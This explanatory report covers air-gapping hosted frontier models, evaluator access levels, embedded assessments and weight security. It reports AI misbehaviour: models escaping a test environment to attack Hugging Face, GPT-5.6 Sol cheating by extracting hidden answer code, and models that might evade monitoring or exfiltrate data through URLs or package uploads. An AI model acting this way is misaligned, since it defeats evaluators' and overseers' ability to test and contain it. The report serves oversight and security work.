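# Why hosted frontier AI models are hard to air-gap, and what the alternatives offer

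## What would it mean to air-gap a model that runs in someone else's data centre?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them and keep the strongest ones closed, mainly by not releasing the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. Customers get hosted inference instead. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and hosted means that the developer or its cloud partner does this on its own machines. Users send requests and receive replies over a network through an API (application programming interface).

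Outside evaluators mostly work under the same arrangement. These government institutes, non-profit organisations and companies test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some of these tests are themselves risky. A long-established way to contain risky computer systems is the air gap, which leaves a system with no network connection to anything outside it. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, security experts said that air-gapped test environments may now be essential, according to *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

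With a hosted model, though, it is not obvious what to disconnect. The evaluator's machines and the model are in different buildings, and the test can't run without the network that connects them.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a web server. The evaluator sets up a practice server with a secret file on it and gives the model the task of finding the file. The model's output is text, so the evaluator needs more software to turn that text into action. An agent loop is the program that sends the model its task, reads its replies and passes on the commands it asks for. A tool sandbox is the isolated machine on which those commands run. The model, the loop and the tools together make up what people call an AI agent. One request then goes as follows:

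1. The agent loop, on the evaluator's machine, writes a message that contains the task and a description of the available tools, for instance a tool for running shell commands. It sends the message to the developer's API.
2. The developer's servers run inference. They pass the text through the weights, which sit in the memory of the servers' chips, and generate a reply piece by piece.
3. The reply travels back to the agent loop. It contains a tool call, a command in a fixed format, such as an instruction to list the files in a directory. So far nothing has happened to the practice server, because a tool call is only text.
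4. The agent loop reads the tool call and hands the command to the tool sandbox.
5. The tool sandbox carries out the command, and the agent loop collects whatever the command prints.
6. The agent loop adds this output to the conversation and sends it to the API, and the cycle resumes at step 2.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, a free testing framework with this cycle built in. The basic version, documented in *inspect_ai.model*, ends when the model stops calling tools. The standard agent in *inspect_ai.agent* keeps going until the model submits an answer.

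If the model issues one command per reply, a run of 200 commands takes 201 requests to the API, counting the one that returns the final answer. These requests carry the task and the result of every command, including the contents of any file the model opens. By the end of the run, nearly everything the model has seen in the test has passed through the developer's servers.

### Three places, three network rules

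Inspect keeps these parts separate on purpose. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, UK AISI describes the separation of inference from the environment where tool calls take effect as a distinguishing feature of the design. Inspect itself sits outside the tool sandbox and sends commands into it. The institute has helped others adopt the same sandboxing tools, among them the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, so the layout is fairly common in the field. With a hosted model it comes out like this:

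| Part | Where it runs | Network access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference | The data centre of the developer or its cloud partner | Must accept requests from users |
| Agent loop | The evaluator's machine | Must reach the API |
| Tool sandbox | A container or virtual machine that the evaluator controls | None, unless the task itself calls for some |

METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the network rules for Hawk, the system on which METR runs its own tests. Hawk's runner, the process that contains the agent loop, is treated as trusted. It makes all the calls to the model, and its outgoing traffic is unrestricted. The tool sandbox is treated as untrusted. By default, it can reach only the other containers in the same test and the service that looks up network names. It also contains no API key, so an agent that gained full control of its sandbox would still have no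 credential there for calling the model directly.

A sandbox's network setting therefore isolates only part of an evaluation. Inspect can start a container without a network by using the setting "network_mode: none". UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that this setting applies only to processes inside the container, while the evaluation process and the model provider stay online. A tool's code also runs in the evaluation process, except for the work it explicitly passes to the sandbox, so a web-search tool can give an agent internet access even when its sandbox has no network. An evaluator can also leave the container itself online by accident. Inspect's automatically generated configuration turns off the container's network, but a custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker, the container software, allows outbound internet access by default.

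Evaluators also have to restrict more than network access. UK AISI sorts isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use), host (whether the model can escape from the sandbox into the machine underneath) and network (which outside systems it can reach). An air gap acts only on the network axis. If host isolation fails, an agent in an offline sandbox can escape onto the machine that runs the agent loop, which is online. UK AISI also warns that a sandboxed agent might one day use injection attacks to reach Inspect's own code, and it is considering defences. OpenAI made a similar distinction after the July incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it set one requirement for stronger sandboxes around model-written code and another for network controls, designed so that a single compromised workload would not by itself open a way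 to the internet.

### What counts as an air gap

The usual definition of an air gap comes from Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference document of the internet's main standards body. An air gap is an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, and any logical connection between them "is not automated", so data crosses only when a person moves it. Shirey's example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with someone carrying a disk from one to the other. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) has the same definition, taken from a US government glossary.

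Shirey's wording leaves some doubt about wireless links. When a web security standards group debated the point, Josefowitz (2022) argued in *Definition of "Air Gapped"* that switching off the wireless connection in software should not be enough, and that crossing a real air gap should require a physical act that leaves physical evidence, such as a cable that should not be there.

Several weaker measures are often called air gaps or used in place of one. A private network link, which is a dedicated line or an encrypted tunnel between two organisations, protects their traffic from outsiders, but data still flows through it automatically in both directions. A firewall blocks unwanted programs and remote users and lets the rest through. A list of allowed hosts (a "whitelist" in the Commission's glossary) blocks everything except the named destinations.

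Of these, the allowed-host list comes closest to an air gap, but METR acknowledges that an agent can still send data to a host on the list, for example by uploading it to a public index of software packages. Hawk's stricter mode reduces this risk with a proxy, an intermediary that by default accepts only the kinds of request used for fetching pages, with an exception that lets agents copy code from a few large code-hosting sites. METR points out that the proxy still doesn't restrict what the address of a requested page can contain, so an agent could put a secret in a web address and request that page.

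Commercial usage is looser. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical air gaps", in which encryption and access rules separate systems on the same network. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists logical and cloud versions, which it describes as more practical but less robust than the physical kind. By Shirey's definition, these are not air gaps. The difference matters here because every filter is software, and some of the models under test are very good at finding flaws in software.

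### Three purposes under one name

People who ask for an air gap around a frontier model may want any of three things, and each puts the boundary in a different place.

One purpose of an air gap is to contain the agent, so that it can't attack or damage anything outside the test. The agent acts through its tools, so the boundary belongs around the tool sandbox and has to stop commands and network traffic from getting out. Where the weights are stored hardly matters for this purpose, as long as the model's replies can take effect only inside the sandbox.

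Another aim is to keep the weights from being stolen, whether by a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee. The weights are a set of files, so the boundary belongs around the machines that hold them. Hosted inference already provides part of this protection, since an evaluator who receives only text never has the files to lose. The servers are not air-gapped, because users must be able to reach them, but there is one fewer location to guard than if the evaluator had a copy.

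The last is to keep the test material secret, this time from the developer as well. A government may want to ask a model questions that draw on classified knowledge of nuclear weapons. A biosecurity group may have written questions that would themselves help someone planning an attack. Even harmless questions lose their value as a test if they end up in the next model's training data. Organisations that handle classified material commonly divide their systems into a high side, for sensitive information, and a low side. Shirey notes that moving data across an air gap between two such security domains may involve an "upgrade or downgrade operation", a formal change in the data's sensitivity level. Sending a request from the high side to a commercial API would be a downgrade, and the agent loop would require one at every turn.

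These aims conflict. Hosting helps protect the weights but exposes the test, because the text has to be sent to where the weights are. On-premise deployment, which runs the model on hardware at the evaluator's site, can keep the questions private but leaves a copy of the weights with the evaluator. An air gap at that site would prevent theft over the network, but not theft by people with physical access to the machines. Secure enclaves, hardware-protected areas that shield code and data even from the machine's owner, are an attempt to keep both the weights and the test secret.

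### Where a gap can and cannot go

An air gap around everything the evaluator owns, the agent loop and the tool sandbox together, would cut the request path at step 1. The agent loop could not send its message to the developer's servers, so the test would never begin. Any arrangement that lets the message through, whether a private link, a firewall rule or an allowed-host list with the API as its only entry, is an automated connection and so does not meet Shirey's definition of an air gap. Better engineering does not help, because inference needs the text and the weights in the same place, and in hosted inference they start out on opposite sides of the gap.

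An evaluator could keep its own machines air-gapped in the strict sense by having a person copy each request onto a disk, carry it to a connected computer, submit it, and bring back the reply. Someone could also read every message on the way. This is feasible for a single question, but the run of two hundred commands would need two hundred and one round trips, and more demanding tests are longer still. The questions would not stay secret either, because the text would still reach the developer's servers.

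A narrower boundary around the tool sandbox alone does work, because none of the six steps requires the sandbox to have a network connection. The agent loop can send commands and receive output through the software that manages the container. According to METR's documentation, a container with its network switched off cannot reach the internet or even its neighbours, yet the trusted runner can still execute commands in it and read its files. Because the runner's access is an automated channel, the sandbox is cut off from the network but not air-gapped in Shirey's sense. That may be enough to contain an agent, provided that host isolation holds and the agent loop passes output only to the API. It does not keep test material secret, because the loop sends the sandbox's output to the developer.

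OpenAI owns its models and the machines they run on, and in October 2026 it took the training of its most advanced models off the live internet. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that full isolation was still not possible because tests needed some outside connections to run and to be monitored.

The obstacle at step 1 disappears if the evaluator has a copy of the weights. Inspect can also call models that run locally, and UK AISI lists several programs for this, including vLLM and Ollama. For machines with no network connection, Inspect has an option to use sandbox images already stored on the machine instead of building them, and a command that downloads the remaining tools in advance. The evaluator can then run inference, the agent loop and the tool sandbox behind one air gap, without sending any data outside it.

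## How do outside evaluators reach frontier models today?

Outside evaluators rarely get the copy of the weights that a fully offline test requires. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Double Blind Evals* that they knew of no external evaluator who had received unencrypted frontier weights to protect the integrity of a benchmark (a set of test questions). They include staff from Google, evaluation organisations and Singapore's government AI safety institute, so they would probably have heard of an exception, but they were also proposing an alternative to handing over weights.

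Their statement covers only that purpose. They add that many evaluators do get direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, such as tests of a model's internal values. This access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as evaluators it employs. Most others use the developer's API.

### Special testing configurations

The model that outside evaluators test through an API is often different from the one customers use. In these cases, the developer gives them access to an unreleased model, or to one with some of its safeguards removed, but the model still runs on the developer's servers.

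Developers build two kinds of safeguards, and a tester may want access without one or both. The first is training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. A "helpful-only" version has not had that training. The second is misuse classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests or replies, which the developer can switch off for a trusted tester. With the safeguards in place, an evaluator who asks for a working cyberattack and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model is unable to write one or a safeguard stopped it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that usage limits on a public API may leave testers with too few replies for a statistically sound result.

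When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it API access to the final version of the model, a version that METR calls "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide for its coding agent and answered a questionnaire about risk.

Even so, METR could not produce a firm measurement. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and the higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Better access to the model would not have fixed this, because the problem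 was in the test.

Attackers target evaluators' API credentials. METR (2026) disclosed in a security update that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March 2026, though the key gave access only to public models.

### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators have had no common way to describe how much access a test involved. Charnock and colleagues proposed one in January 2026. Each of their three access levels specifies how deeply the evaluator can examine the model, how much the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. Each level includes everything in the level below.

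| Level | What the evaluator can do | Tests this permits | Tests this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model before release, including helpful-only versions and versions saved during training; read its raw reasoning; switch classifiers on and off | Question sets, agent tasks, searches for prompts that defeat the safeguards | Anything that needs further training, exact probabilities or a view of the model's internals |
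| AL2, grey-box | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data; change how it selects words; see its word probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Drawing out hidden abilities, measuring rare behaviour, targeted attacks on the safeguards | Reading or altering the model's internal states |
| AL3, white-box | View and change internal states; train the model towards an objective of the evaluator's choice; inspect the classifiers directly | Searching the internals for signs of deception, attacks that alter internal values instead of the prompt | None of the tests listed here |

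The main weakness of black-box testing is that it depends on sampling. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who collects 1,000 replies still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. At AL2, the evaluator can see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. The evaluator can use these to calculate the chance of a specific dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. The calculation covers only that exact wording, so the evaluator still has to think of the right answers to check.

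A model that refuses a request or deliberately does badly on a test may still be able to do the task. Fine-tuning, which is further training on relevant examples, can bring out that ability and gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

At AL3 the evaluator can also use activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. The evaluator can train a small program called a probe to look for activation patterns associated with, for example, lying. Charnock and colleagues report that methods like this have found harmful behaviour that prompting missed, but the evidence comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

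Evaluators also get more information at each higher level. At AL1, the developer provides the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), an outline of the training topics, a list of safeguards and brief statements about its own test results. AL2 adds a detailed description of how the developer ran those tests. At AL3, the evaluator gets the full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data and the exact thresholds at which the filters act.

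Charnock and colleagues designed the levels partly to interpret the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not spell out what that means in practice. It does name three standards that a company might use, and the authors match one level to each:

- AL1 corresponds to "best practice" and is the minimum. The Code already requires signatories to give evaluators the least-safeguarded versions and their reasoning for monitoring after release. The authors infer that tests before release probably need the same, since the risks and costs are similar.
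- AL2 corresponds to "the state of the art", because developers had at some point offered outsiders most of what it contains, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities.
- AL3 corresponds to "more innovative" methods that go beyond current practice.

This is the paper's reading of the Code, and it acknowledges that others are possible. It also notes that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance. The Code is more specific about time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is too short even for AL1.

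None of the three levels requires the weights to leave the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer even white-box methods through an API, so that the evaluator requests activations or a training run from a model on the developer's servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, defines white-box access more broadly, as full access to the weights, architecture and training data. An evaluator offered "white-box access" therefore needs to ask where the model will run. If it runs on the developer's servers behind an API, the evaluator can study it closely but still can't air-gap it, and the developer receives the fine-tuning examples along with the test questions.

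### Bringing the evaluator to the model

API testing has usually come late in a model's development, and until recently evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, the saved version that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like July's attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see through an API, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

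METR had reached a similar view after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that if a later model misbehaved less, the model might only have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring, and that checking this would require deep access to internal systems. A copy of the weights on an air-gapped machine would not provide that access either, because it would come without OpenAI's monitoring records, earlier checkpoints or staff.

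The alternative is to bring the evaluator to the model. METR took a step in this direction in early 2026 with a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw chains of thought.

Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic supplied the six team members with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. It is also working with the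 biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations whose staff will work with the company's internal systems, each on a different subject:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the team as six people, for four months.
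- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can question checkpoints from the run and read the monitoring records.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal only.
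- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training.

Goodfire's work involves something close to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the work looked more like contract work than an outside assessment.

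Embedding brings the evaluator to the model, so the weights do not have to move, but it gives the evaluator less privacy than an API does. Transluce, for example, may run some of its own tests, but OpenAI supplies the devices and the infrastructure. Embedding therefore suits questions about how a company trains and monitors its models, but not tests whose contents the company must not see.

### Who can redact, delay or veto a report

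Evaluators who see confidential material have to accept some control over what they publish. The terms have changed quickly, but as late as October 2026 METR published a review that it had agreed to under older rules. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the whole review.

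| Arrangement | What the developer may remove or block | What the evaluator may still publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR testing GPT-5.6 Sol through the API | OpenAI could block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | Parts that relied only on public information |
| Jurkovic and colleagues reviewing Anthropic's report | Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication | Nothing that Anthropic vetoed |
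| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic may require redactions of non-public information but has no veto | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; results on internal-only models stay unpublished | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

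OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal. Transluce will give its full findings, including those on internal-only models, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

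A developer's formal powers over a review are a poor guide to how much the public learns from it. Anthropic held a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, yet it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic had no veto over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much deeper access, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

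The deeper access produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't see the evidence behind much of the reasoning, so they have to take it on trust.

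### How deep should access go?

Evaluators complain that API access gives them too little information to reach confident conclusions. They also complain that it leaves them dependent on the company they are assessing, which chooses the model version, the length of the test and often what they may publish. They have no direct way to check which model is answering, and the model may change before release. METR defended OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report as a reasonable check for confidential details, and said the review had not changed its conclusions. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

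Developers accept the general case for outside testing. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such tests help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. The argument is over how much outsiders should see, and it has continued inside the embedded programmes.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the November programme fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research's team, the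 team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary programme but agreed that it did not meet Altman's promise.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessment yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

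These replies reflect a worry about leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic feared embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so such a ban would have to apply to individual staff rather than whole organisations.

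Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and API-based tools, and that AL2 is already "clearly within reach". That is plausible for technical access to a model, but less convincing for the information that embedded evaluators want. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. For example, how a company has sped up its own research is both a trade secret and a central safety question. Better security can reduce the chance that an evaluator leaks this information, but under the current agreements the developer still largely decides how much of it the public may read.

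## Why do developers keep the weights to themselves?

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product of the whole training effort at once, whereas the trade secrets that an embedded evaluator might carry to a rival are scattered through a company's code, documents and conversations. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, exam ​ines how thieves might do this, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Much of the later debate uses the report's terms.

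### A stolen copy can't be recalled

Training a frontier model costs far more than running a finished one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has stolen the weights needs hardware to run the model, and RAND estimated the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

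From then on, the developer cannot control the copy. Requests to a hosted model pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can block misuse or close the customer's account, but a stolen copy runs on the thief's machines. The thief can also train away the model's refusals. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Even if the police seized the stolen files, nobody could be sure that there were no other copies.

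Meta had already lost control of a model in this way. In February 2023 it gave an earlier model, LLaMA, to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly two, that had leaked irreversibly. The LLaMA leak is a problem for anyone who wants to test a model offline, because a developer would have to give a copy to an evaluator with an air-gapped laboratory, much as Meta gave copies to researchers.

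### Each new site adds ways in

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software and using stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and the vast majority have real-world precedents. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. One way is to find another, less secure copy, so a thief who can't get into the developer's data centre has a reason to try everyone else who holds the weights.

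A second site needs administrators and guards as well as evaluators, and an attacker can bribe, threaten or deceive any of them. RAND points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for and invent a cause that matches the employee's beliefs, such as more openness about AI. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with authorised access to the weights should fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. For the third of its five security levels, RAND suggests limits of 50 people with direct access on an isolated network and 20 with the right to make copies, and an evaluator's team would use up some of those places.

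The site also has its own servers, network equipment and maintenance contracts. RAND counts even the air conditioners as part of the supply chain, and it mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. At the third level, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer, and no third-party service may have access to the weights. The settings RAND says it considered include on-premise deployment by a separate organisation, so it evidently did not mean to rule out an outside evaluator's copy altogether, though the rule might do so if read literally.

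### RAND's five security levels

To build its scheme, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and asked experts how feasible each method of theft was for each class. It then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which it was needed. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has all the protections of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Examples of what it adds |
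|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Basic access control; encryption of the weights on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central storage sites; software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
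| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber organisations | Separate machines for the weights; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use; eight layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer fails. SL2 includes no measures against insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

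In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It is still a goal in 2026. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for AI data centres, appeared this year. In an essay for the US think tank IFP, members of the RAND team propose a national "sprint" to reach SL5. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what mattered most for AI security. A government strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The paper concludes that AI companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone. It discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit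 from some of the recommendations.

It is harder to find out which level any developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate because the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker adds that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. A company that allowed this would fail SL2. So when a developer declines to hand over weights on security grounds, the evaluator usually can't check how well the developer guards its own copies, or what standard a second site would have to match.

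### How long would a terabyte take to leave?

The size of the weights helps the defender. In 2024, RAND estimated that frontier models were in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. An attacker who breaks in remotely still has to send all that data out, and the defender can limit outgoing traffic.

Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy a model with 1 terabyte of weights in about 2.2 hours. If the system limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, the same copy takes 1,000 days, which gives the defender almost three years to notice.

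RAND's own limits are tighter. At SL3, researchers may run any code on the weights as long as the total output stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year. The example limit for SL4 is higher, at 5%, but it covers every continuous connection to the outside. Hardware, such as a low-bandwidth cable, enforces the SL4 limit, so an attacker who controls the software can't remove it.

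A thief may not need the full terabyte, however. Models often work reasonably well with each weight compressed to 4 bits, and in designs that divide the work among partly separate "experts", even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that what a thief needs is at most a tenth the size of the full files. The right-hand column applies that reduction.

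| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 1-gigabit connection | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights a year | 100 years | 10 years |

The cap has to apply to the total exported across all accounts. RAND also suggests an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker with one stolen account would need more than 83 years to export a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 could do it in 20 months, far faster than RAND's 1% limit permits.

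RAND's experts disagreed about whether such caps are practical. Some thought them very useful, with almost no side effects, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt normal use. The disruption depends largely on how many people the system serves. A service that sends 1,000 characters to each of a million customers sends a gigabyte in total, while a 200-command test with 2,000-character replies produces about 0.4 megabytes. A cap that would severely restrict a popular product would therefore hardly affect a testing laboratory.

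Capping network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a pocket-sized disk can hold a terabyte. RAND's SL4 therefore adds guards on every route to the machines and bans phones, laptops and USB sticks near them.

### What an evaluator's site would have to guard against

A thief who steals the weights from an evaluator's laboratory gets the same model as one who steals them from the developer's data centre. The laboratory therefore needs the level of protection the model warrants for as long as the copy exists, whether the weights arrived over a network or on a hand-carried disk. Encryption helps protect the files in storage and in transit, but ordinary hardware has to decrypt them to run the model.

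Hurel and colleagues give the most detailed public breakdown of the risks that evaluators bring. They worked with 39 experts to define seven categories of risk and rate them for different types of access. Their summary counts six types, while the main text has seven: queries, reading a model's internals, changing them, configuration, training and evaluation data, connected tools, and computing infrastructure. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access gives real help, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings for the types closest to the weights, with plain queries for comparison, are these:

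| Risk | Queries | Reading internals | Changing internals | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: getting a working copy | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction: learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated | Low |
| Model manipulation: altering the model, for instance with a backdoor | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
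| Safety bypass: getting round its safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure: leaking material by mistake | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise: misusing an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence: access that outlasts the agreement | Medium | Not rated | High | High |

An evaluator with its own copy has all four kinds of access at once. Judged by the worst rating in each row, the risk is high in every category except capability reconstruction, though this overstates the danger in some respects. Hurel and colleagues worry about manipulation because a tampered model affects everyone who uses it afterwards, but changes to a separate copy in a laboratory would not reach the developer's customers. A stolen login is also of little use to a remote attacker if the machines have no network connection.

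The ratings for theft and accidental exposure are harder to discount. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require an evaluator to destroy its copy after the test, but the developer then has to trust that no other copy survives. They describe all their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical, so the matrix is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

### What hosting does not prevent

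Even plain queries carry a medium risk of theft in the matrix because they make distillation possible. Someone sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. This doesn't require breaking into the data centre, because the API provides the answers. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that researchers also use the technique legitimately.

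On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. MeriTalk reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since late 2024. CyberScoop explains that they allegedly spread their requests across accounts and platforms, which makes the pattern harder to spot.

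An egress cap designed to protect the weights is little help here. A billion tokens of text take up roughly 4 gigabytes, which could be sent out in four days under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day.

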